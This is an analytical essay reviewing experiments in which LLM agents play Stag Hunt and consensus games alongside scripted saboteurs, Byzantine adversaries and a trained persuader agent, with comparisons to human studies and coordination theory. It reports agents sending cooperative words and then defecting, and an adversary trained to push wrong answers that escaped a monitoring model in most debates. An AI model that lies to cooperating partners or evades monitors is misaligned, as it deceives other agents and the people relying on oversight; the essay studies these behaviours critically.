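At the start of each trial with a saboteur, the program replaces the model in a randomly chosen seat. A model is therefore honest in about 15 of the 20 trials with one saboteur and in about 10 of the 20 with two. Claims about how a particular model reacts to betrayal in either condition rest on roughly that many trials.

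Groups with a lying agent should be compared with El Mir and colleagues' own honest groups, which caught the stag in 77% of rounds. The earlier version of the game is a less certain baseline because its reported results conflict. El Mir and colleagues cite 96.7% cooperation with one-word messages, but the abstract of Madmoun and Lahlou's published paper gives 48.3%, almost exactly half, and doesn't explain the difference.

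### What the honest agents did

With one constant saboteur, honest agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. They averaged 50% over all five rounds, but that includes the first round, before any betrayal. Over the last four rounds they must have averaged about 38%, so El Mir and colleagues overstate the agents' persistence when they conclude that about half keep cooperating after they detect the betrayal.

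With two constant saboteurs, the rate fell from 100% in the first round to 23% in the second. The fall was larger than with one saboteur, which suggests that some honest agents thought a player might still cooperate after one betrayal. If an agent is sure that one saboteur will defect again, adding a second makes no difference. An agent that thinks saboteurs might change has less reason to cooperate when two of them would have to change instead of one. The size of the difference is uncertain, since 20 trials contain only 60 honest choices per round with one saboteur and 40 with two.

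The saboteur's refusal to join the stag hunt caused most of the honest agents' losses. Without a saboteur, an agent earned about 8.0 points a round, from 10 points in the 77% of rounds that succeeded and 3 points for each choice of hare. With one constant saboteur, only hare earns points, so honest agents, which hunted hare half the time, earned 1.5 points a round. An agent that trusted the others in the first round and then hunted hare in the remaining four would have averaged 2.4. The saboteur's refusal therefore accounts for about 5.6 of the 6.5 points that each honest agent lost per round, and the honest agents' persistence in hunting stag accounts for the other 0.9.

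### When persistence is a mistake

If a player is certain to defect again, the best reply is hare, and each further attempt at stag loses 3 points. The honest agents didn't know they faced such a player. Their prompts contain no mention of an adversary or of how many rounds remain, and a single betrayal could have been an error.

Suppose the first hunt has failed and an agent knows that four rounds remain. It can hunt hare in all four and collect 12 points, or it can try stag once more and switch to hare if that fails. If x is the chance that the next hunt succeeds and the group then keeps succeeding, the second plan yields an expected 40x + 9(1 − x) points, which is more than 12 when x is above about 10%. The required chance rises to 12.5% before the third round, 18% before the fourth and 30% before the fifth, while each new betrayal makes it less likely that the betrayer will start cooperating.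 It is therefore much harder to defend a fifth attempt after four straight betrayals by the same player than a second attempt after one.

Models may not weigh the future in this way. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a similar game. Each player either joins a project, which pays nothing if too few join, or takes a sure payoff. Models joined 73% of the time on average when the prompt said the current round was the last, and 75% of the time when it gave a 99% chance of another round.

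The agents interpreted similar histories very differently in their written reasoning. After the first betrayal in one trial, Mixtral wrote that Agent 2 "is likely to hunt hare again based on their history" and hunted hare for the rest of the game. After four betrayals in another trial, Qwen wrote that the cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

Mixtral's trace contains a second broken promise. Mixtral, playing as Agent 1, sent "commit" before the second round and then hunted hare, so Agents 3 and 4 saw two players send a cooperative word and fail to join. If Mixtral had sent "hare", its partners would have had a reason to take the 3 points too. In the fifth round of Qwen's trial, all four players were still sending cooperative words ("stag", "Together", "coordinate" and "pledge").

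If honest agents send such words whatever they intend to do, the words carry no information, and the group has drifted into babbling. Two traces are too few to show how common this is. If it does happen, one liar could also make the honest agents' messages worthless, and that damage could outlast the liar in a game where the hunt doesn't need everyone.

### Two types of response

El Mir and colleagues classify the models by how often they switch permanently to hare after a betrayal when playing an honest agent. Models that do this in more than 50% of trials are "Defection-Prone", and those below 50% are "Cooperation-Persistent". Mixtral, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet are mainly Defection-Prone, while Qwen and Llama are mainly Cooperation-Persistent. The names are a little unfair, since switching to hare is the best reply to a constant saboteur.

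Defection-Prone models averaged 2.42 points a round and Cooperation-Persistent models 0.45. This gap mostly reflects how the models were classified. When only hunting hare earns points, an agent's average payoff is 3 times the share of rounds in which it hunts hare, so the Defection-Prone models hunted hare 81% of the time and the Cooperation-Persistent models 15%. The Defection-Prone models did about as well as any player could after trusting their partners in the first round.

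El Mir and colleagues also express the gap as a ratio of 5.4. This ratio depends on the length of the game and would be infinite if the persistent models had never hunted hare. The difference of about 2 points a round is easier to interpret.

Parts of the classification look stable. In groups of two to six players, Mixtral switched permanently in nearly every trial and Qwen in almost none. Qwen also stayed in the same class in all three line-ups, so its behaviour doesn't depend on one particular set of partners.

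GPT-4o is harder to classify. El Mir and colleagues put it in different classes in different groups, and its habit of hunting hare before any betrayal also appeared in the third line-up, in 4 of 14 trials. They treat this behaviour as a third type. A rule about switching to hare fits it badly, because the agent is already hunting hare. In larger groups, both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet gave up at intermediate rates, which a 50% cut-off hides. For example, a model that gives up in seven of 15 trials gets the opposite label from one that gives up in eight.

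El Mir and colleagues also searched 14,400 pieces of reasoning for recurring themes. All the models discussed payoffs in over 90% of their reasoning, which the researchers take as a sign that the types differ in risk tolerance and not in strategic awareness. The theme counts look unreliable, though, because they put "betrayal detection" at 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet. A fifth of the reasoning comes from first rounds, when no player has betrayed anyone, so at most 80% of it could describe an earlier betrayal.

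The types may also depend on the wording of the game. El Mir and colleagues doubt that the types are fixed traits, because the split between them disappeared when the researchers hid some messages without telling the agents. This is weak evidence because the agents had little betrayal to respond to in those trials, which had no saboteur and almost perfect cooperation.

A better reason for doubt comes from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports tests of four models on the prisoner's dilemma. When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated almost every time, even when the experimenters rescaled the payoffs. When the options were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models chose erratically between them. Each condition had only a handful of runs per model, but the change was large. El Mir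 and colleagues used the names "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare" throughout, and those names will have appeared in many texts about trust in the models' training data. Qwen might not persist if the options had neutral names.

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. The three line-ups are only a partial replication, because Mixtral and Qwen play in all of them and every model in the third also plays in the first or second.

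### A saboteur that cooperates half the time

When the saboteur hunted hare only half the time, the group caught the stag in 12% of rounds, and honest agents hunted stag 61% of the time. If the first round went as it did with the constant saboteurs, nearly all the honest agents hunted stag in it, and about half of those first hunts succeeded. Those successes alone would account for about 10 of the 12 percentage points, so the group would have caught the stag very rarely in later rounds.

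The honest agents earned 2.37 points a round, which is 10 × 0.12 from successful stag hunts plus 3 × 0.39 from hare. They wavered between stag and hare, and did worse than if all three had always hunted the same one. They would have expected 5 points each from always hunting stag, and would have got 3 each from always hunting hare.

No honest agent could have fixed this alone. Its two partners each joined about 61% of the time, but hunting stag against this saboteur is only worthwhile if they each join at least 77% of the time, so an agent that predicted their choices correctly would choose hare. The group needed a way to agree to keep hunting stag despite occasional failures. The players could send messages, but every player was already sending words like "commit", including players that didn't mean them.

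The half-time saboteur earned 11% more than the honest agents. El Mir and colleagues suggest that its occasional cooperation kept the others uncertain and let it exploit their hesitation. The intervals around the two payoffs overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Even a real difference wouldn't show that the saboteur exploited the honest agents. All four players get the same 10 points from a successful stag hunt, so the saboteur can finish ahead only by hunting hare more often than the honest agents. It hunts hare 50% of the time by design, and they did so 39% of the time. That gap alone should give it an advantage of 14%.

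The saboteur's advantage is also a poor measure of harm. The constant saboteur earned 3 points a round, twice as much as its honest partners, so defecting at random was the less profitable form of sabotage. If the honest agents had all kept choosing stag against the half-time saboteur, it would have earned 6.5 points a round and they would have earned 5. Its advantage would have grown to 30%, but every player would have been much better off.

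### Does alignment training make agents exploitable?

"Alignment tax" usually refers to the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave well. El Mir and colleagues use it to mean the points that persistent models lose to a saboteur. They worry that training for cooperation may produce agents that behave well individually but are easy to exploit in a group. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether persistence comes from alignment training, model size or architecture, because all three vary between the model families.

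Persistence in this game may not be prosocial. Hunting stag alongside a constant saboteur benefits nobody, since the saboteur still gets 3 points and the other honest agents get what they would have got anyway, whereas cooperating after a betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma benefits the partner. The prompt had told every agent to maximise its personal score, so the persistent models seem to have forecast badly. Linking bad forecasts to prosocial training would need further argument.

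A better test compares the same model before and after alignment training. Liu and colleagues did this in the *Coopshift* experiments with seven families of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each family at three stages: the raw pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds, without messages or a saboteur.

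In the joint-project game, the payoff from a successful project was between 5% and 40% higher than the sure payoff. The table shows how often agents joined when they could see the last 40 rounds.

| Extra reward for success | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained on preferences or rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 86.8% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
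| 5% | 87.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Alignment training made the models somewhat less willing to join the hunt, especially when the payoff for success was only slightly higher than for the safe choice. Across six games, including this one, showing agents 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 11 points in the fully trained models and by 1 point in the pretrained ones. Cooperation fell more in the fully trained version in six of the seven model families. These results are evidence against the idea that alignment training produces dogmatic cooperators.

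The comparison has its own weaknesses. The pretrained models joined at nearly the same rate whatever the reward, so they may have mostly ignored the payoffs. None of the models faced a player that lied to them, so *Coopshift* doesn't measure exploitability directly.

Some other models cooperate readily with cooperative partners but stop when a partner defects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in a round of the cooperation games, depending on what the other player had just done.

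| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B also played in El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt. Claude's quick withdrawal after a defection in Affonso's games fits its Defection-Prone label. Llama's behavior is more surprising, because it was persistent in the Stag Hunt but rarely cooperated with anyone in Affonso's games. It cooperated slightly more often after a defection. Its persistence in the Stag Hunt therefore did not reflect a general tendency to cooperate. Affonso named the options with neutral letters, so differences in option names and payoffs could each explain part of the contrast. The estimates for the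 Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from one trial per combination of game and opponent, and no false promise preceded the defections in Affonso's games.

One of Affonso's results supports a limited version of the alignment tax. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when its partner had no later round in which to reward it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. A Claude agent paired with such a partner would probably lose points in the last round, after benefiting from cooperation in the first nine.

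Developers can also train agents directly to cooperate selectively. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. They were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the most persistent model in El Mir and colleagues' study. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned close to the full cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, and they defected against a partner that always defected. These results are averages over eight training runs. They suggest that cooperating doesn't have to make an agent exploitable, at least in a two-player game where it can see who defected.

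### Newer models in a similar game

Shi and colleagues' Weakest Link game has a similar structure to El Mir and colleagues' game, which is not commonly used to test newer models. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns 3 times the lowest effort in the group minus 2 times its own. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents chose full effort in every round, so each agent earned the maximum of 5 points per round.

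Adding GPT-5.2 agents, which were less reliable but not scripted to lie, changed this. With one in the group, the four Claude agents averaged 3.84 points when it announced first and 4.82 when it announced last. With two, the three Claude agents averaged 0.62.

The payoffs also show that the Claude agents lowered their effort to limit their losses, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did in the Stag Hunt, though the joint project still failed. An agent that kept its effort at 5 while another chose 0 would lose 10 points in that round. The Claude agents earned slightly more than the GPT-5.2 agents in the same groups, and since all five agents share the same lowest effort, the Claude agents must have put in slightly less effort on average.

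## Adding an adversary to a consensus task

An adversary in a consensus task can't make success impossible just by refusing to join, as the saboteur in the four-player Stag Hunt can. If the honest agents fail, the cause must be how they responded to the adversary, how the game ends, or a weakness they would have shown without an adversary.

In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. The group has up to 50 rounds of proposals and votes to agree on one of these starting numbers. The honest agents have no preference for any number, so they lose nothing by agreeing.

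### Groups with no adversary

Berdoz and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of four, eight and sixteen. Even with no adversary, only 41.6% of games ended in valid consensus.

| Honest groups | Valid consensus |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Four agents, both models | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
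| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |

A very simple program would succeed every time if each agent announced its starting number and then adopted the smallest number announced. All the agents would hold the same valid number after one exchange. The models had no such rule and were prompted to look at what most agents were proposing. In a group of eight, however, the starting numbers are all different 56% of the time. The agents then have no most common number to follow and must find a way to break the tie, a difficulty unrelated to trust.

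The agents may also have had too little information. The summary they read covers only the previous round, so an agent could no longer know the numbers the others started with. Yet to answer the voting prompt, it must judge whether the group has agreed on "a valid initial value".

The effect of the warning alone is unclear because the 16-point gap is between a warning and a reassurance. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as omitting any reference to Byzantine agents, but the prompt they print states that there are none and adds "trust them!" A neutral prompt might give a result between the two or outside them. The number of games is also uncertain. They report 600, but 25 games for each of the 12 combinations of model, group size and prompt would make only 300. The gap has a margin of error of about 10 points with 600 games and about 15 with 300, so the change of prompt probably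 had some effect in either case.

### Larger groups and stronger models

Other models can agree in much larger groups. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it all the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, and their prompts never told them to agree, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

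For nearly all the models, one formula approximately describes how an agent chooses. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the agent picks the first with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 picks that opinion about 60% of the time, which leaves the majority no stronger. With β = 2, it does so 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

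Unanimity requires a larger β in a larger group. When nearly all the agents agree, each still picks the other opinion with probability about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so groups above a certain size are very unlikely to agree unanimously. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

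De Marzo and colleagues' agents choose between two opinions, which is easier than choosing among 51 numbers. They also update one at a time, so two agents can't swap positions by each adopting the other's, and they don't have to vote to stop. Their success therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo would succeed in Berdoz and colleagues' game. Still, models differed enormously on De Marzo and colleagues' task, which is a good reason not to treat two small Qwen models as representative.

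Results were similar on a harder task. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, put 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half the agents would receive £0.20 if the group agreed on red and £0.15 if it agreed on blue, and the other half the reverse. Six open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 129 of 180 (71.7%). Sol failed in all 30 games played without messages in a network of tight clusters and succeeded in 86% of the rest. The two totals cover different mixes of conditions, but only the open models' mix included messages to the whole network, which helped them most.

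Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less stubborn than the open models and followed the majority of its neighbours more closely. Model size doesn't explain the open models' results, because the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, was one of two that matched or beat human groups when messages reached the whole network. None of these agents faced an adversary. Following the majority closely might protect a group from a lone liar, or it might help several liars who first made their choice look popular.

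### What the adversaries changed

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B, and ran 25 games for each number of adversaries. They conclude that even one adversary "collapses consensus success", although they show the rates only in a chart. Most failed games ran out of time, and few ended in agreement on an invalid number. Even a configuration with no successes in 25 games could have a true success rate of up to 13%.

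Some of the damage may come from the rule for stopping, because when adversaries never vote to stop, a larger share of the honest agents must do so. Suppose the honest agents have already agreed and each votes to stop with 90% probability. The game would end in that round 96% of the time with one adversary, when six honest votes are enough, but only 43% of the time with three or four, when all eight are needed. The group could vote again in later rounds, but any honest agent that changed its number in the meantime would undo the agreement.

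Adding adversaries also makes the group larger, and larger groups did worse even when every agent was honest. An experimenter could separate the effect of size from the effect of the adversaries' arguments by adding silent agents instead of adversaries, which would propose nothing and never vote to stop. If the honest agents failed to agree as often with the silent agents as with the adversaries, the arguments would not be the cause.

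Theory would predict a different failure. Every agent sees the same messages, so if the honest agents all adopt the smallest number announced, they still agree in one round, however many adversaries there are. But an adversary could announce 0, and the honest agents would adopt it even if none of them had started with it.

Berdoz and colleagues count that as a failure, although no protocol could rule it out in a group this small. Neiger (1993) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that when some agents may behave arbitrarily and the group must agree on a value that an honest agent started with, the number of honest agents needed depends on how many values are possible. If there are f adversaries and every agent hears the same announcements, the group can safely adopt any number announced by more than f agents, because at least one of them is honest. With m possible numbers, there must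 be more than m × f agents to guarantee that some number has that much support. For 51 numbers and one adversary, that means at least 52 agents, far more than the nine to twelve in this experiment.

That limit can't explain the results. It concerns whether the agreed number is valid, but the groups mostly failed to agree on any number before the deadline. A simple rule would have prevented this. Anand and Pappas also found that LLM agents failed to agree where theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. The models seem to struggle to settle on a common rule and stick to it.

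### People with paid saboteurs

Hajaj, Joveski and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on people in *Robust coordination in adversarial social networks*. They recruited 556 people online to play 1,080 games. In each game, 20 ordinary players had 60 seconds to settle on the same colour, red or green. They could see only their neighbours' choices in a network, and each earned $0.15 for playing plus $0.20 if all 20 matched. Some games added two or five adversaries, who each earned an extra $0.40 if the ordinary players failed. Nobody knew how many adversaries there were or which other players were adversaries. In some games, players could send messages to their neighbours.

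Ordinary players reached consensus in 58% of games without adversaries and significantly less often in games with them. Being able to talk raised the consensus rate by 23.5% with no adversaries, 35.1% with two and 54.5% with five, even though the adversaries could send messages too.

Hajaj and colleagues conclude that communication is more valuable when there are more adversaries. But the increases they report seem to be relative, and a small gain looks large when the starting rate is low. If half of the games without adversaries allowed messages, communication raised the success rate in those games from about 52% to 64%, or 12 points. With five adversaries, the success rate without messages would have to be at least about 22% for the gain to be as large. There is good evidence that communication helped even when adversaries were present, but it is less clear that their presence made it more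 helpful.

Adversaries could also hinder consensus through their position in the network. In 34% of the games with five adversaries, removing them would have split the ordinary players into disconnected groups. Those games ended in consensus about 14% to 15% of the time. Hajaj and colleagues compare this with 17%, the rate expected if two groups each agreed 58% of the time and chose the same colour half the time. That benchmark is probably too low, since small groups agree more easily. If the adversaries had cut off a single player, only the other group would have needed to reach agreement internally, and the expected rate would be 29%. The adversaries' behaviour may therefore have done more harm in these games than the comparison suggests.

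In an earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018), Hajaj, Yu and colleagues classified 45% of all messages as attempts to coordinate on a colour, such as "all green", and another 12% as reports of what the sender's neighbours were choosing, such as "5/5 red". Adversaries were more likely than other players to recommend a colour that most of their neighbours were not choosing. This difference disappeared when the majority was larger than three players, so adversaries seem to have avoided obvious lies. Their reports about their neighbours were less accurate than those of ordinary players, but only slightly less accurate than those of players whom the program had publicly marked as trustworthy, so some of the false reports may have been mistakes.

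Hajaj and colleagues also describe the adversaries as surprisingly quiet, with 3.9 messages per game compared with 20.6 for an ordinary player. The second figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that each ordinary player sent a message about every three seconds, and nearly four times as many as the 5.6 from trusted players, who had the same goal. The figures may be totals for all the players in each role. If so, ordinary players and adversaries each sent about one message per game, and the adversaries weren't unusually quiet.

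Marking some players as trustworthy barely changed the overall consensus rate, though it did help when there were five adversaries and players could talk. The trusted players didn't know who the adversaries were either, so adversaries could still mislead them.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that talking protects people from saboteurs but doesn't protect LLM agents.

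| | Hajaj and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues, with adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest players | 20 people | 8 copies of Qwen3-14B |
| Adversaries | 2 or 5 people | 1 to 4 copies of Qwen3-14B |
| Options | 2 colours | 51 numbers |
| What each player sees | its neighbours' choices | every agent's proposal |
| Messages | allowed in some games | a public reason with every proposal |
| How the game ends | automatically, when all honest players match | when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop |
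| Time limit | 60 seconds | 50 rounds |

The rule for ending the task may matter most. The people succeeded as soon as all 20 showed the same colour, even if they didn't know it. The LLM agents had to recognise that they had agreed and then vote to stop, and the adversaries' votes counted too. Some of the LLM groups that timed out might have succeeded under the rule used for the people.

In earlier experiments with human players, a progress bar showed how close the whole network was to consensus, and talking to neighbours made little difference. Hajaj and colleagues removed the bar, and think that talking helped because it replaced some of the missing information. Berdoz and colleagues' agents already see every proposal, so messages can add less information. Their experiment also has no silent condition, so it can't show whether the public reasons helped the honest agents or the adversaries.

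A closer comparison would combine Jones and colleagues' network game with Hajaj and colleagues' payoffs, and add two or five agents told to prevent consensus. Running this game with and without messages would show whether communication helps LLM agents in the same way it helps people.

### Adversaries trained to persuade

A model that is prompted, but not trained, to disrupt a group may not be very good at it. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted adversary with a trained one. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B had ten rounds to agree on a number from 0 to 20, with one adversary in the group.

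| Adversary | Honest agents reached consensus |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% |
| Chooses a random number each round | 30.4% |
| Always chooses an extreme number | 24.4% |
| Language model prompted to prevent agreement | 32.4% |
| Language model trained to prevent agreement | 14.0% |

The trained adversary lowered the consensus rate by 31.8 points, more than twice as much as the prompted adversary did. The prompted adversary did no more harm than random numbers, so its arguments may have contributed nothing. The consensus rate without an adversary was low partly because the experimenters had told one honest agent to be stubborn and another to be suggestible.

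The same study tested debates over multiple-choice exam questions, in which the adversary argued for a particular wrong answer. Honest agents' final answers were correct 68.9% of the time without an adversary, 61.0% with an untrained one and 25.4% with the trained one. In 68.5% of the debates with the trained adversary, most of the honest agents chose the answer it promoted and a separate monitoring model failed to identify the adversary. An adversary that promotes a particular wrong answer can evidently lead honest agents to settle on a bad answer, which Berdoz and colleagues' adversaries, which only tried to prevent agreement, rarely did.

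When Ju and colleagues tried the trained adversary against other models in the number game, it was the most harmful adversary for four of the six models tested and ineffective against one, Gemma-3-12B. Honest agents learned to resist it through further training on examples of its attacks, after which they answered 68.8% of the debate questions correctly with the adversary present. Ju and colleagues did not then retrain the adversary against these agents.

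## Changing who hears whom, and what agents are told about it

In most of the experiments so far, every agent could read every message. Hiding some messages leaves an agent less sure of what the others intend and what they know. Game theorists have shown that doubt about what the others know can stop a group from acting together, even when each member has heard from enough willing partners.

### Knowing what the others know

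The usual illustration is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals can win only by attacking together, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but won't risk attacking until he knows the message arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. The second then won't risk attacking until he knows the confirmation arrived, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee that the generals attack together or not at all. Suppose some plans could, and consider one that uses the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it uses the fewest.

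The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) notes that ordinary human coordination never reaches this ideal, so people can evidently coordinate with less than full common knowledge.

Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, asks which networks give people enough common knowledge to act together. In his model, each person joins a revolt only if she is certain that enough others will, and she tells her neighbours how many participants she requires. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, stand in a ring and each requires three participants, including herself. A hears from B and D but not from C, so she knows that three people, including herself, are willing. But if C were unwilling, B would know of only one willing partner,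 A, and would stay at home. A therefore can't count on B. All four stay at home for the same reason, although each knows that enough people are willing.

Now suppose A, B and C all talk to each other, and D talks to only one of them. A, B and C can each be certain of the other two, so they revolt. This network has four links, the same number as the ring.

Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, concludes that a network helps people coordinate in exactly two ways. Later joiners learn about earlier ones through it, and those who join at the same stage gain common knowledge. De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, adapts the model to a stag hunt with many players. He finds a design that works whatever mixture of cautious and bold players the group contains. A core of players all talk to each other, and everyone else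 listens to them. The core has as many players as the most cautious player requires. In a group of four, if the hunt needs all four players, the core is the whole group, which amounts to broadcast; if it needs three, a core of three and one listener is enough.

The table applies this reasoning to four agents that tell the truth and won't accept any doubt.

| Hunters needed | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
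| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 4 | works | fails | fails |
| 3 of 4 | works | fails | fails |
| 2 of 4 | works | works | works |

Relaying messages would let agents in the ring and the star coordinate. In another version of Chwe's model, news travels one link further in each period. Any two agents in a four-agent ring or star are at most two links apart, so all four could act together after two periods. An experimenter could test this by adding a second message stage in which each agent reports what it heard.

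These models leave out lying. De Jaegher accepts Aumann's objection that a player may promise to act regardless of its plans, so his players report whether they are available to act, rather than what they intend to do. In a broadcast game where Agent 2 is a saboteur, it may be common knowledge that Agent 2 sent "stag", but only Agent 2 knows that it will hunt hare.

### How much doubt the payoffs allow

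Chwe's rebels insist on certainty because a failed revolt would be so bad for them. In the four-player Stag Hunt, by contrast, stag is worth choosing if the hunt has at least a 30% chance of success. Suppose each agent is willing to hunt stag with probability p, reports this truthfully, and hunts stag if it is willing and every word it sees is cooperative. The table shows how large p must be for this strategy to make sense.

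| What the agent sees | Players whose words it can't see | p needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All words (broadcast, or the hub of a star) | 0 | any |
| Both neighbours' words (ring) | 1 | 0.30 |
| The hub's word only (outer agent in a star) | 2 | 0.55 |
| No words | 3 | 0.67 |

In El Mir and colleagues' honest broadcast groups, agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round. An agent that expects the same of players it can't hear should also hunt stag in the ring and the star. But if it expects its neighbours to hunt hare because they can't hear every message, it should hunt hare too. With these payoffs, success and failure in the ring and the star are both consistent with theory.

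### What happened when agents knew, and when they didn't

El Mir and colleagues tested broadcast, ring and star networks without a liar, in two versions of 20 trials each. In the disclosed version, they told each agent in its prompt whose messages it could see. In the silent version, they removed the same messages without telling the agents.

| Condition | Group cooperation rate | Individual stag choices | Points per agent per round |
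| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed broadcast | 70% | 82% | 7.6 |
| Disclosed ring | 5% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Disclosed star | 0% | 24% | 2.3 |
| Silent broadcast | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Silent ring | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Silent star | 80% | 88% | 8.4 |

Honest agents hunted stag 50% of the time in broadcast with a constant saboteur, and agents in the disclosed ring and star did so less often. Telling agents about a restriction therefore reduced their cooperation more than betraying them in every round did. This may be partly because a saboteur gives the others no cause for suspicion until the first round is over.

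The models differed in the same way as they had after a betrayal. In the disclosed ring, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, compared with 8% for DeepSeek and 7% for Mixtral. Llama and Qwen again earned less. Given these rates, Mixtral must have earned about 3.3 points a round and Llama about 1.5.

The paper's abstract claims the silent results establish that agents cooperate less because they reason about hidden information, not because they lack it. The body presents this only as a conjecture. On this account, an agent that learns of hidden messages starts to worry about players with unknown intentions, while an agent that doesn't know about these messages takes the visible words at face value.

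The missing words can't have caused the collapse on their own, because agents in both versions of the ring were missing the same words. Group cooperation in the silent ring was also high in the other two line-ups of models, at between 96% and 100%.

The results for the star are less clear. The silent star did 20 points worse than silent broadcast, and disclosure can't explain the gap because the agents didn't know about the restriction. The 20 failed rounds must have come from at least four of the 20 trials. Seeing only one other player's word may therefore do some harm in itself.

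### What else the prompts changed

The disclosed and silent versions differed in more than disclosure.

| Feature | Disclosed ring and star | Silent ring and star |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement about which messages the agent can see | yes | no |
| Request to consider unseen players, ending "Is it safe to cooperate?" | yes | no |
| Number of players | four | not given |
| Record of earlier rounds | apparently complete | only players the agent can hear |

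Telling agents the number of players seems to matter by itself, since cooperation was higher when they weren't told, even in broadcast, where nothing else was hidden. One reason may be that leaving the number out makes the group look smaller. An outer agent in the silent star sees only one other player's word and past actions, so it might reasonably think it is playing a two-player game, where it would need only 30% confidence in its partner. The researchers may not have removed the number completely, because the payoff rule in the printed action prompt mentions "ALL 4 players" and their list of changes to that prompt doesn't include this line.

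The question about safety is a more obvious problem because it asks the agent for exactly the reasoning that El Mir and colleagues propose as the explanation. Even if the agents often wrote about worries over unseen players, that would be weak evidence that the worries arose spontaneously. The question alone doesn't seem to cause a collapse, since the disclosed broadcast prompt appears to include it too, and group cooperation there was close to the honest baseline. But an agent in broadcast has no unseen players to consider, so the same question could reduce cooperation far more in a ring.

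The filtered record can't explain the perfect results in the silent ring, because no agent there hunted hare, so the filter had no betrayals to hide. The filter may matter more in the silent star. If a hidden player hunts hare, an outer agent that hunted stag gets 0 points even though every player it can see also hunted stag. That should be impossible under the rules in its prompt, so a failed hunt may reveal the silent restriction.

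The disclosure was also incomplete. An agent that read "All 4 players' words are visible to you" couldn't tell from this whether the others could see them too. An agent in the ring learned that it couldn't hear one player, but not whether anyone else had the same problem. Chwe's theory assumes that the whole network is common knowledge, as Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, but these agents knew little about the network beyond the limits of their own view.

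### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment would separate the effects of these features by varying each one independently. Four features that can each be present or absent give 16 versions of the ring. El Mir and colleagues tested two of the 16, and those two seem to differ in all four features.

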